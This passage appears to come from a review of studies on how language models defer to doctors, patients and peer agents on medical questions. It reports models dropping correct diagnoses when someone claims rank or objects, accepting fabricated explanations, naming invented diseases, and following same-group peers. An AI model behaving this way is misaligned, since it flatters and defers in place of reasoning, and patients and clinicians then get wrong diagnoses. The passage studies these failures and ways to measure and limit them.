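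Premature closure fits the results better. The models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the third, when they made fewer than two requests on average. Several gave their final diagnosis without looking at the genetic results that determine the treatment. Models that obtained more information also tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.69), although this may be because stronger models both ask better questions and know more about blood cancer. The length of the exchange may also have contributed. Braitsch and colleagues note that models often handle long conversations less well than short ones, and a case could exceed 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) by the third round.

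The researchers could read the full written reasoning of 17 models. They had Claude Opus 4.6 search it for errors, and it found some in 89 of 1,008 responses (8.8%). The most common errors included premature closure, anchoring, and ending the search after one plausible explanation. These labels may be unreliable, since the physicians in the study by Zwaan and colleagues agreed poorly on which biases were present. Claude Opus 4.6 was also one of the models tested, though a researcher checked a sample of 50 responses.

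The models differed greatly in how well they recovered from a poor first diagnosis. Claude Opus 4.5 ended with the right diagnosis in all six of the cases it had first got wrong or partly right, Claude Opus 4.6 in seven of eight, and Qwen3 Next 80B, a smaller model from the Chinese company Alibaba, in one of 14. Braitsch and colleagues compare the models' failures to those of inexperienced doctors, but the comparison relies on other research because no doctors worked through these cases.

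To test whether the first diagnosis caused the mistakes, researchers could give a new copy of the same model all the information the first copy had by the third round, but leave out its earlier diagnoses. If the new copy did better, the early diagnosis would have been hurting the first copy's performance. If both made the same mistakes, the cause would more likely be missing information or knowledge.

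## Do models give way to a wrong answer because an expert backs it?

A model may receive a colleague's opinion along with the facts of a case. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) attributed the same opinion to people of different rank, which none of the hospital simulations did. It tested three language models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-plus and Claude Sonnet 5.

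They used 308 questions about patients, each with five options and about as hard as the later stages of the US licensing exam. They changed the questions only by adding one sentence, which said that a medical student, a resident, an attending physician (a fully trained hospital doctor) or a specialist in the field had diagnosed the case and chosen a particular answer.

### The same answer from a student and a specialist

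The table shows how often two of the models switched to the clinician's answer when their own had been different, and how accurate they were when the clinician was right and when the clinician was wrong.

| Who names an answer | GPT-4o switches to it | Claude Sonnet 5 switches to it | GPT-4o's accuracy, answer right and wrong | Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy, answer right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
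| Nobody | – | – | 71.4% | 80.8% |
| Medical student | 2.0% | 3.5% | 68.2%, 70.2% | 76.6%, 79.4% |
| Resident | 3.2% | 5.4% | 68.8%, 68.7% | 83.1%, 81.7% |
| Attending physician | 5.4% | 7.4% | 73.3%, 69.1% | 85.7%, 80.2% |
| Specialist | 12.8% | 14.4% | 81.5%, 64.9% | 89.6%, 74.9% |

Both models followed a specialist far more often than a student. Rank had less effect on Qwen3.7-plus, which switched its answer 3.1% of the time for a student, 6.3% for an attending physician and 5.8% for a specialist.

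This rise is not in itself an error if specialists are right more often than students. A specialist's right answer raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 points and a wrong one lowered it by 6.5, so her opinion would help on balance if she were right more than about 39% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5 the threshold is 40%. If she were right on 85% of the questions and her mistakes fell at random, GPT-4o would score 79% with her help, compared with 71% alone and 85% if it copied her every time. Claude Sonnet 5 would score 87% with her help. By this rough estimate neither model deferred too much, though nobody measured how well specialists do on these questions.

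The result for medical students is harder to defend. Both models were less accurate when a student gave the right answer than when they saw no opinion, and more accurate when the student was wrong. Guessing among five options gives the right answer 20% of the time. If a student does any better than that, her choice is at least weak evidence for the answer she picks, yet the models treated it as weak evidence against that answer. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the models implicitly rate themselves above juniors and below specialists, but that would only justify ignoring a student's answer, not moving away from it.

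The drops amount to about ten questions for GPT-4o and 13 for Claude Sonnet 5, so chance could explain part of them, and Qwen3.7-plus improved by 0.6 points. But in *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) found the same pattern in some smaller models. They added a line to exam questions saying which answer a first-year student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician favoured. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 54.3% without the line. Its accuracy rose by 38.1 points when a physician endorsed the right answer and fell by 35.6 when a physician endorsed a wrong one. It also fell by 12.7 points when a first-year student endorsed the right answer. Google's Gemma 3 12B lost 9.2 points when the student was right and gained 1.3 when the student was wrong.

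### Track records, hospitals and countries

A job title is only indirect evidence of how often someone is right. In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues instead told the model how it and the physician had each done on nine earlier cases. Without this record, GPT-4o switched to the physician's answer in 5.4% of disagreements. It switched in 0.8% when the physician had been wrong all nine times, and in 18.8% when the physician had been right all nine times and the model wrong. For Claude Sonnet 5, the corresponding rates were 4.1%, 2.4% and 16.6%.

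Four of the five answers the physician could name were wrong, so in most disagreements the case itself gave the model a reason to keep its answer. This helps explain why the switching rate was only 18.8% for a physician with a perfect record. With that record, GPT-4o corrected 59.1% of its errors when the physician named the right answer, and abandoned 12.0% of its right answers when he named a wrong one. Claude Sonnet 5 corrected 69.5% and abandoned 11.1%. Both models therefore combined the physician's record with their own reading of the case.

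GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 14.3 points when a physician who had been wrong nine times out of nine gave the right answer. This drop, unlike the one for students, is defensible, because an answer is less likely to be right if someone who does worse than guessing picks it.

Other labels were less informative and had smaller effects. GPT-4o switched in 6.6% of disagreements when the physician worked at a leading academic hospital and in 2.8% when the physician worked at a rural community hospital, while the hospital barely affected Claude Sonnet 5. All three models followed physicians from the United States most often. GPT-4o switched in 6.4% of disagreements with them, compared with 4.3% for physicians from Cameroon. The questions resemble US exams, so an American physician may be slightly more likely to know the expected answer, but that seems a weak reason to rank doctors by country in general.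 GPT-4o also followed women (7.6%) more often than men (5.0%), whereas respiratory therapists in a simulation that Garber and colleagues cite followed men more often.

Zhu and colleagues also told GPT-4o that a case was high-risk and that the evidence for its diagnosis was 95% certain. A physician with a perfect record still led it to change 15.6% of its right answers to wrong ones. GPT-4o's average stated confidence was then 91.5 out of 100 for wrong answers and 92.0 for right ones, so a doctor could not have used it to spot the errors.

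### Reasons move GPT-4o more than rank does

Colleagues usually explain why they disagree. In a further experiment, GPT-4o first answered alone, and a physician then told it that it was wrong and named another answer. Some replies gave the physician's rank, some gave an explanation, and some gave both. The explanations for right answers came with the questions. For wrong answers, the researchers had GPT-4o write the explanations in advance by telling it that the wrong option was correct and asking it to justify the diagnosis.

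| What accompanied the physician's answer | Right answers GPT-4o abandoned | Wrong answers GPT-4o corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2% | 19.6% |
| Rank | 3.8% | 28.3% |
| Reasons | 31.2% | 93.5% |
| Rank and reasons | 38.7% | 97.8% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o responds to convincing explanations without reliably judging whether they are correct. It accepted nearly a third of the fabricated explanations. It accepted three times as many of the valid ones, but their validity may not explain the whole difference. The two kinds of explanation were tested on different questions, and even when the physician gave no reasons, GPT-4o was much more willing to abandon wrong answers than right ones.

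At these rates, a physician's explanations would raise GPT-4o's accuracy by about 28 points if he were always right and lower it by about 22 if he were always wrong, so they would help overall if he were right more than about 44% of the time. The fabricated explanations may have been unusually persuasive, since their writer had the full case and only had to defend one answer. No doctors read them, so we don't know how many would have fooled a person.

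An explanation also mattered more than rank when GPT-4o received the case and the opinion together. A medical student who gave a valid explanation corrected 58.0% of its errors, compared with 36.4% for a specialist who gave none. A specialist who also gave the explanation corrected 89.8%. Some of the extra trust in the specialist may be sensible, because a reader who can't check every step of an argument has reason to consider who made it.

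### Three physicians, a committee and a guideline

Zhu and colleagues then took the questions each model had answered correctly and told it that one physician, three physicians or a hospital review committee disagreed. The table shows the share of these correct answers that the models abandoned when the message did not include an alternative answer.

| Who disagrees | GPT-4o | Qwen3.7-plus | Claude Sonnet 5 |
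|---|---|---|---|
| One physician | 0.0% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Three physicians, unanimously | 9.7% | 28.5% | 39.8% |
| Review committee | 29.6% | 13.2% | 21.5% |
| Three physicians, but a guideline supports the model | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

When the message did name a wrong answer, GPT-4o abandoned 1.4% of its correct answers if the message cited one physician, 22.0% if it cited three and 24.1% if it cited the committee. The test included only questions that GPT-4o had first answered correctly, so every revision was harmful. If three physicians had reached the same view independently, a model that is right 70% or 80% of the time would often be right to reconsider, but GPT-4o could not tell from the message whether they had.

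The last row shows that citing a competing authority almost eliminated the changes. One sentence saying that the current clinical guideline supported the model's original diagnosis was enough, although the models could not look up the guideline. If a user mistakenly said that a guideline supported a wrong answer, the model might therefore hold to it just as firmly, though Zhu and colleagues did not test this on answers that began wrong.

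### An expert's hint about an image

Models seem to rely more on a hint when they are less able to judge the evidence themselves. According to *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs*, a news report from the Radiological Society of North America, Dietrich and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 400 four-option questions in the style of radiology board exams. Half were text only and half included an image. The researchers added one of three kinds of misleading prompt.

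| Added prompt | Accuracy on text questions | Accuracy on image questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 59.5% |
| Confident, expert-like statement | 63.7% | 14.6% |
| Suggestion that the more sophisticated answer is better | 74.7% | 15.1% |
| Striking but misleading fact | 80.4% | 19.9% |

Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, so scores of 14.6% to 19.9% mean that the prompts were steering the models towards wrong answers, not just confusing them. Suppose that a model either copies the expert-like statement or answers as well as it would have without it. To produce these scores, it would need to copy the statement on roughly a quarter of the text questions and three quarters of the image questions.

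The expert-like statement did much more damage than the other two prompts on text questions, but on image questions an appeal to sophistication was almost as harmful. The collapse on image questions therefore seems to come more from weak reading of images than from respect for experts. Dietrich attributes the effect of authority to training that rewards models for following confident wording. His experiment cannot test that explanation. It also cannot separate the effect of a confident tone from that of expert rank, because the statement had both.

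Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026), in *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, came closer to separating the effect of an expert's backing from the effect of the wrong suggestion itself. They gave five models, including ChatGPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 200 cases in Turkish about diseases of the mouth and jaw, and asked for a diagnosis in the model's own words. One version of each case said that the finding was thought to be associated with a particular wrong diagnosis. Another said that a specialist radiologist had stated that the finding was consistent with the same diagnosis.

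The models' accuracy ranged from 53.5% to 65.0% without a hint and from 28.5% to 44.0% with the specialist's hint. The odds of following the wrong diagnosis were 2.92 times as high when it came from the specialist as when it was unattributed. For example, a model that followed the unattributed version 25% of the time would follow the specialist 49% of the time. Part of the difference may come from the wording, because "is thought to be associated with" in the unattributed version is a vaguer claim than the specialist's statement.

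Geduk and colleagues found no overall difference between image and text cases in how often the models followed a hint, unlike Dietrich and colleagues. Geduk's models had also been about equally accurate on both kinds of case, whereas Dietrich's did much worse on images. Most of Geduk's images came from textbooks, and the models may have seen some of them in pretraining. Both results fit the idea that a hint has the most influence where a model is least certain, which is also where following a real expert would help it most.

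### What changes inside a model

Rank could influence a model's answer through a superficial association with certain words or through something more general. Mammen and colleagues looked for a more general influence in the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. They collected correct answers to the same questions in styles ranging from an expert's technical prose to a beginner's chatty explanation, with no job titles. They then subtracted the average activations for beginner-style text from those for expert-style text to get a steering vector, which represents the difference between the two styles.

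Mammen and colleagues then gave models wrong answers endorsed by a board-certified physician and subtracted this vector from the activations as the models processed the question. This moved accuracy back towards its level without an endorsement. Adding the vector instead made low-ranking endorsers more persuasive. The vector was built only from writing style but changed how models responded to job titles, which suggests that the models represent the two in overlapping ways. However, they report the recovery only for wrong endorsements, so subtracting the vector might also make a model ignore physicians who are right.

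A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026), studied three small models. It found that a late layer weakens the representation of the correct answer, and does so more when the endorser's rank is higher. The researchers call this erasure, but step-by-step reasoning recovered some of the correct answers, so some of the information must remain. Correcting the activations with an average vector did not reliably undo the effect, so the earlier steering result looks less general.

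*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) also found that a wrong opinion suppresses, in a model's later layers, what the model has learned, but concluded that the user's claimed expertise hardly matters. Models agreed with wrong opinions more often when the prompt was worded "I believe" than when it was worded "they believe". In the experiments by Mammen and colleagues, the prompt described an expert who was not the user. An expert label may therefore matter less when the user is the expert, because models already tend to agree with users. This would fit the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, in which models gave extra weight to users' claims.

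Where the opinion appears in the prompt matters too. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that five models followed an authority's wrong claim up to 9.9 percentage points more often when it came after the question than before it. The wording was identical in both positions, so this difference is clearer evidence of an error than a preference for specialists is.

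Mammen and colleagues also conclude that reasoning models are about as susceptible as others. Their method tests this poorly, because they read off the probabilities of the answer letters without letting the models write anything first, so the reasoning models couldn't use their main advantage, which is reasoning before they answer.

### A chief of medicine who keeps pushing

In *When Correct Beliefs Collapse*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked nine models 800 medical questions, put them through three rounds of escalating pressure in conversation, and counted how many initially right answers were wrong by the end. For GPT-4o, 16.2% of them were wrong when the user only kept asking it to check. The share was 58.1% when the user argued that another answer was safer for the patient, 63.1% when the user offered plausible but false physiology, and 96.2% when the user wrote as a "Chief of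 Medicine".

Yet Zhu and colleagues had found almost no such effect in the same model. They repeated the same objection to GPT-4o ten times, word for word. The model changed a correct answer at some point in 22.7% of conversations when the user merely disagreed, but in only 9.7% when the user claimed to be a physician and 8.3% when the user claimed to be a senior physician. After ten objections from a user claiming to be a senior physician, 94.0% of the answers were still correct.

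The chief's rank is unlikely to explain this gap, because the other experiment also had a senior doctor. Xiao and colleagues wrote messages that escalated in response to the model's previous answers, which probably put more pressure on it than a repeated sentence. Their comparison condition removed the disagreement as well as the rank, because they asked the model to check its answer without saying it was wrong. The 96.2% therefore measures the combined effect of rank, disagreement and insistence. Sending the same messages from a first-year student would show how much rank contributes.

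The other models varied widely. Averaged over the four kinds of pressure, GPT-4o kept 41.5% of its right answers and Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B kept 1.6%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and the full-sized reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 each kept more than 85%. Qwen3-4B, also small, kept 80.4%, although it started with fewer right answers than GPT-4o. Medical knowledge is therefore a poor guide to how often a model keeps its right answers under pressure.

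A model should keep its right answer here because the user supplies no new facts about the patient. But Xiao and colleagues found that training a model to hold firm could make it harder to correct with valid evidence.

### Does the objector need to be an expert?

Patients also disagree with models, usually without claiming medical authority. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) had nine models rank five possible diagnoses for each of 1,391 cases written in the first person. Another model then played the patient and insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three turns without adding any symptoms.

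By the end, the models ranked the patient's diagnosis first in 23.2% of conversations. When that diagnosis was a close alternative to the right one, they did so in 32.1% of conversations on average, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 10.7% and GPT-5.6 Luna at 15.7%. The researchers also had patients claim to have diseases that do not exist, such as "Vorliera syndrome". Gemma 3 27B ranked the invented disease first in 50.0% of these conversations, GPT-5.6 Luna in 2.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 in none. A patient's insistence is almost no evidence for a disease the model has never encountered, so it is hard to justify adopting the diagnosis as a matter of caution.

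How often models adopted a patient's diagnosis depended heavily on how the patient argued for it. They did so most often, 43.0% of the time, when the patient claimed to have a rare disease that doctors had long dismissed. The rate was between 12.6% and 21.9% when patients cited websites, cited other AI systems or wanted to avoid a frightening diagnosis.

Models changed their leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations when the patient expressed mild doubt without naming a disease, compared with an average of 42.7% when the patient named a wrong diagnosis. A model can compare a named disease with the symptoms and reject it, but it may treat an objection that names no disease as a request for another suggestion. Most models changed their diagnosis much less often when the patient asked a clarifying question, so the length of the conversation does not explain the effect.

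Not all these changes reduced accuracy. Nearly two thirds of the cases came from a difficult collection on which models are often wrong at the start, and replacing one wrong diagnosis with another doesn't lower accuracy. But on the easier exam cases, every model became less accurate. When the patient suggested a close alternative, Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy fell by 12.0 points and GPT-5.6 Luna's by 11.6. The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning modes, so the losses might be smaller in normal use.

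Patients could also mislead older models. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, Zuo, Wan and Wang found that a patient with a firm but wrong self-diagnosis lowered accuracy by 7 to 39 points in six models, including GPT-4o. These patients stressed the symptoms that fitted their diagnosis and played down the rest, so the models were given a slanted account of the case as well as the patient's opinion.

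Some appeals to authority misled models about medical images more often than others. *EchoBench* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) showed models 2,122 medical images with misleading remarks from imagined patients, students and physicians. GPT-4.1 gave the suggested wrong answer 67.1% of the time when a student cited a senior figure, but 50.3% when a physician expressed confidence in their own judgment. The physician's rate was barely above the 48.7% for a patient who repeated what family or friends had said, and below the 63.4% for a patient who had read something online. The researchers kept only remarks that had worked in trial runs, so the absolute rates are probably too high.

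Outside medicine, Bajaj and Tiganj found a much stronger effect of expertise. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026), they told four models how friends, experts or other language models had answered yes-or-no questions. When nine experts agreed on a wrong answer to a reading-comprehension question, the models gave that answer 36.5% of the time. They gave it 16.0% of the time when nine other language models agreed on it, and about as often when nine friends did, which is not far above their ordinary error rate of 10% to 12%. When a disagreement between an expert and another language model led a tested model to change its answer, the new answer matched the expert's 91% of the time.

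The experts in this experiment were right exactly half the time, so their answers were uninformative on average, but the models had no access to that figure. If nine experts are each right 70% of the time and answer independently, their agreement multiplies the odds in favour of their answer by about 2,000, so a model that gives the opposite answer a 90% probability should switch. By that standard, the models followed the experts too rarely, although on reading questions they could also check the answer in the passage.

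Friends had little influence here, but in the study by Manoranjan and colleagues, patients had a great deal of influence just by expressing doubt. The most obvious difference is that the friends' answers were part of the original question, whereas the patients objected to a diagnosis the model had already given.

### Separating the label from the objection

Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, measured the effects of an objection and of an expert label separately. Five models answered 1,989 yes-or-no questions from short excerpts of biomedical abstracts, scientific papers and contracts. The researchers then followed up the same first answer in three ways: asking the model to reconsider, telling it that another assistant disagreed, or telling it that another assistant specialised in the field disagreed. The other assistant gave no reasons.

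Tang and Lin could read the probabilities that two of the models assigned to their answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, asking again multiplied the odds of the opposite answer by about 1.2, an anonymous objection by 3.2 and an expert's objection by 5.4. For Mistral 7B, the factors were 1.2, 36 and 221. On the logarithmic scale the researchers used, the expert label accounted for about a third of the total shift in each model, and the objection itself for most of the rest.

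Labeling the objector an expert made four of the five models change more answers. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, abandoned 16.9% of its right answers when the objector was an expert and 10.0% when the objector was anonymous. Claude Sonnet 4 changed more answers with the label but was no less accurate than without it, while Gemini 2.0 Flash changed fewer and was 2.4 points more accurate. On the biomedical and scientific questions alone, Claude Sonnet 4 also changed fewer answers when the objector was an expert. An expert's disagreement still lowered the accuracy of all five models, by 1.9 to 16.1 points compared with their first answers.

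Tang and Lin explain these losses with a simple calculation. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *h* the share of right answers that the model changes, and *b* the share of wrong answers that it changes. On a yes-or-no question, every changed wrong answer becomes right, so

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *b* − *a* × *h*

Revising answers raises accuracy only if *b* ÷ *h* is greater than *a* ÷ (1 − *a*). A model that starts out 90% accurate must be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a right one. In a version of the test where the expert also gave reasons, GPT-4o-mini began with 91.8% of its answers right. It corrected 70.0% of its wrong answers and abandoned 27.7% of its right ones, but its accuracy fell by 19.7 points because it had started with far more right answers than wrong ones.

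The calculation is correct, but the test is harsher than real consultation. The other assistant always contradicted the model, so with a 90% accurate model this "expert" was right only 10% of the time. Real experts mostly agree when the model is right. Suppose a model and an expert are each right 90% of the time and make their errors independently. The model is right and the expert wrong on 9% of questions, and the reverse is true on another 9%. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so the model gains accuracy if it changes wrong answers more often than right ones. All five models did that under expert disagreement, so the behaviour that lowered their accuracy in the test could have improved it with an expert of this quality.

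This objection does not apply to the comparison between labels, because the two objectors were wrong equally often. In Tang and Lin's most controlled version, the anonymous assistant and the expert gave the same two-sentence argument. The expert label raised the share of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini, 5.6 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Deferring more to specialists may be reasonable if they are more reliable, and the models did respond to stated reliability. Adding that the expert might be wrong cut Claude Sonnet 4's share of changed answers from 7.8% to 1.4%.

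Newer models differed in how they handled an objection given without an argument. GPT-5.6 Terra changed its answer 6.8 percentage points more often for an expert than for an anonymous objector, and its accuracy fell 8.8 points when an expert disagreed. Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed any answers and was the only model that lost no accuracy. When both objectors gave the same argument, the expert label had a small effect in all four newer models tested, averaging 2.0 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 3.3).

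## Do models follow a majority of peers?

Several people who agree can sway a model far more than one person can, as Zhu and colleagues found when they compared one dissenting physician with three. Developers also increasingly build systems in which several models, known as agents, exchange answers before the system replies.

Researchers usually test this by having a model answer a question alone, showing it answers they wrote for several imaginary peers, and then asking the question again. They can make the peers right or wrong, unanimous or divided, and count harmful and helpful revisions separately.

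### Six peers who give no reasons

In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) tested four small models that anyone can download on 2,500 general-knowledge, science and logic questions. Six peers each gave an answer in one short sentence, without a reason. In the split panel, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. In the unanimous panels, all six gave the same answer.

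| Model | Harmful revision: split panel, all six wrong | Helpful revision: split panel, all six right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1%, 95.5% | 55.6%, 98.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8%, 79.6% | 44.0%, 59.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 51.7%, 61.3% | 24.4%, 39.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.5%, 18.4% | 3.2%, 5.0% |
| All four | 15.6%, 62.9% | 32.7%, 51.5% |

Compared with the split panel, unanimous wrong peers raised harmful revisions by 47 percentage points, while unanimous right peers raised helpful ones by 19. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct. But the split panel already favored the right answer, which had three votes while no other answer had more than one. That probably protected right answers and corrected some wrong ones, leaving less room for a right majority to help. Under the unanimous panels, the rates were much closer, at 62.9% for harmful revisions and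 51.5% for helpful ones. The remaining gap may exist because the questions a model first gets wrong tend to be harder.

Some revisions depended little on what the peers chose. When all six peers said they were unsure, the models still changed 25.3% of their answers.

Qwen2.5 7B copied a unanimous panel almost every time, but the experiment cannot show whether that was unreasonable, because the prompt did not say how the peers had reached their answers. Suppose each of the six peers is right 60% of the time on a four-option question, and wrong answers are spread evenly over the other three options. If the peers answer independently, their agreement multiplies the odds of their answer against any other by about 8,300, and a model should nearly always switch. If five of them copied the first, the factor is only 4.5, because the copied answers add no evidence.

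Qu and colleagues also gave one peer a title, such as "team leader" or "senior expert". When the panel was split, the title raised the rate of harmful revisions from 15.6% to 20.6% and lowered the rate of helpful ones from 32.7% to 30.4%. When the panel was unanimous, it raised both rates by only two or three percentage points.

In another test, one to five peers with titles backed one answer, while the rest backed a different one. Models switched to the titled peers' answer about 30 points more often with five titled peers than with one, whether the answer was right or wrong. Qu and colleagues attribute this to the titles, but each additional titled peer also added a vote for that answer, so the number of votes could explain the whole increase.

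### What one dissenter does

In Asch's experiments with people, a single ally who gave the right answer cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026). *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) found that a dissenter had a smaller effect on 23 open models, all larger than those in the six-peer study. The table shows how often these models gave up a right answer for the peers' wrong one.

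| Peers | Broad exam questions | Hard science questions | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Wrong majority, one right dissenter | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four wrong peers, unanimous | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |

A dissenting peer helped only when it gave the right answer. When the dissenter gave a different wrong answer, the share of right answers that models kept on the exam questions was only 1.5 percentage points higher, which could be due to chance.

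Models conformed most, and were also most open to correction, on questions where their knowledge was weakest. When the peers were unanimously right, models switched to the right answer on 59.6% of the exam questions they had first got wrong, 70.0% of the science questions and 94.3% of the recall questions. A sensible reasoner would also rely more on others when its own evidence is weak. Some of the right answers that models abandoned were probably lucky guesses, so Hussain and Nielbo looked separately at exam answers that a model had kept against one wrong peer. Models still abandoned 14.7% of these when faced with four wrong peers.

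A model's tendency to conform can also vary between experiments. Llama 3.1 8B abandoned most of its right answers in the six-peer study, but in the experiment about fruit for a meeting room, Bito and colleagues found that it did not conform more when they told it that its peers had additional information about the room.

### Peers of the same kind

Soffer and colleagues tested whether models' tendency to follow peers depends on who the peers are. They showed 12 open models the answers of seven peers who all chose the same wrong option. When the prompt gave no information about the peers, models adopted that option 13.3% of the time. In other versions, the prompt put the peers in the same group as the model or in a different one.

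| How the prompt grouped the peers | Same group as the model | Different group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue team or green team | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Model family | 16.4% | 6.9% |

The team colours were arbitrary and unrelated to who was likely to be right, so the gap between 16.4% and 4.2% is clearly an error. Favouring the model's own family is arguably worse, because models from one family tend to share training data and mistakes, and their agreement should usually count for less than agreement from outsiders. The evidence for that preference is weaker, though, because the rise from 13.3% to 16.4% for same-family peers was not statistically significant. Soffer and colleagues used only wrong majorities, which makes distrust of outsiders look useful, but the same distrust could lead a model to reject outsiders who are right.

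Human peers had less influence than AI peers in this study, whereas Bajaj and Tiganj found that human experts had more. The human peers here were ordinary participants, which may explain the difference.

An ally who gave the right answer did not reliably reduce conformity. When the ally belonged to the same group as the wrong majority, conformity barely changed. When the majority came from the model's own group and the ally from the other group, conformity rose to 21.4%, as if the models treated an outsider's support as evidence against the right answer. These effects mostly disappeared when the models reasoned step by step before answering. Such reasoning also halved conformity to unlabelled peers, to 6.7%.

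### Can a model tell which revisions to block?

A system could benefit from peers without the harm if it accepted helpful revisions and blocked harmful ones. In *One Axis, No Brake*, Hu (2026) explains why this is difficult. A revision is harmful only if the first answer was right, so a filter for harmful revisions has to detect whether the first answer was right.

Hu measured how well models' own signals, such as their stated confidence and the probabilities they assign to answers, separate right first answers from wrong ones. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Across six model families, the best signals scored between 0.64 and 0.89. A filter based on confidence could block about 95% of harmful revisions only by also blocking most helpful ones. A classifier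 trained on the reasons models wrote for changing their answers scored 0.46, no better than guessing.

This limit applies to filters that use only the model's own signals. Hu's prompts included how many peers chose an answer, and sometimes how confident they were, but not how often they had been right before. The peers' track record would also be evidence about the first answer, and the models that Zhu and colleagues tested used a physician's track record when they were given one.

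Hu then let groups of models revise their answers in response to one another. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, groups that began mostly right reached the right consensus 71% to 100% of the time, while groups that began mostly wrong reached it at most 32% of the time. Increasing the group from six agents to 24 did not help. A simple vote would also fail when most members begin wrong, so discussion did not create the error, but it often removed the disagreement that could have warned a user. By contrast, seeing peers' answers reduced clinicians' errors in Centola's networks.

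### Wrong peers on medical questions

The experiments above used general questions, although some of the exam collections include medical subjects. *Agents Catching Agents* (2026), by Cajas Ordóñez, Munnangi and colleagues, used medical licensing questions and two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5. One peer's wrong answer did not sway the model in any of 20 cases, but two peers with the same wrong answer swayed it in 15 of 40.

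The peers' tone also affected the model, which adopted a wrong answer in 42% of 100 cases when the peers sounded confident and in 14% when they hedged. But Hussain and Nielbo found that peers who claimed to be certain were slightly less persuasive than peers who simply stated an answer. Hedging may therefore reduce an opinion's influence more than confidence increases it.

Peers had more influence on chest X-rays. Gemini gave the wrong reading for 40% to 46% of 35 images when it saw no peer opinions, and for at least 97% when two peer "radiologists" both gave that wrong reading. The images came from only ten patients, and Gemini read them poorly even without peer opinions.

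### Why eight answers can share one mistake

Models can also agree on a wrong answer without seeing each other's answers. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) studied a medical question-answering system that samples eight answers, each with an explanation, from a single model. If the answers differ, the system searches medical texts for evidence on the disputed point and asks the model again, for up to eight rounds.

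All eight first-round answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, agreed on 746 questions from a US licensing exam collection. The unanimous answer was wrong on 100 of these questions (13.4%). On an expert-level collection where the system did little better than guessing, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

Independent errors would almost never produce this result. If eight doctors were each right 75% of the time on four-option questions, and their errors were independent and evenly spread across the wrong options, they would all choose the same wrong answer less than once in 100 million questions. The eight samples did so on 100 of fewer than 1,300 questions because they came from one model with one set of misconceptions. Eight different models should share fewer mistakes, but similar training data could still cause some shared ones. Wang and colleagues did not test a panel of different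 models.

### Deciding when to withhold an answer

Their method, ProbeGuard, decides whether the system should answer or refer the question to a clinician based on how agreement formed. If the eight samples never agree, it withholds the answer. If they agree only after further rounds, it scores their average agreement across all rounds, because late agreement is less reliable. The error rate rose from 13.4% for immediate agreement to 58.2% for agreement in the fourth round.

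When all eight samples agree, the votes give no sign that the answer may be wrong, so ProbeGuard runs two checks. It first compares the explanations, on the theory that the samples will cite the same reason if the answer rests on knowledge and invent different ones otherwise. Then it searches for evidence against the agreed answer and has the model answer eight more times given that evidence. On three collections of medical questions, this overturned 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong unanimous answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. The evidence made the difference, since an instruction to play devil's advocate with no new documents overturned none.

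ProbeGuard combines the two checks into a score and answers only when the score is above a threshold. It sets the threshold using questions with known answers, choosing the value that lets it answer most often while a statistical test still supports an error rate below a chosen limit. This guarantee holds only if later questions resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

With an error limit of 15%, the system answered 55% of the unanimous exam questions and got 9.0% of those wrong. Without the filter, the error rate was 13.4%, which was already below the limit. The figures also imply that about four in five of the withheld answers were right. With a limit of 10%, the system could answer only 22% of the unanimous questions, even after Wang and colleagues added more questions for setting the threshold.

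### The auditor who stopped checking

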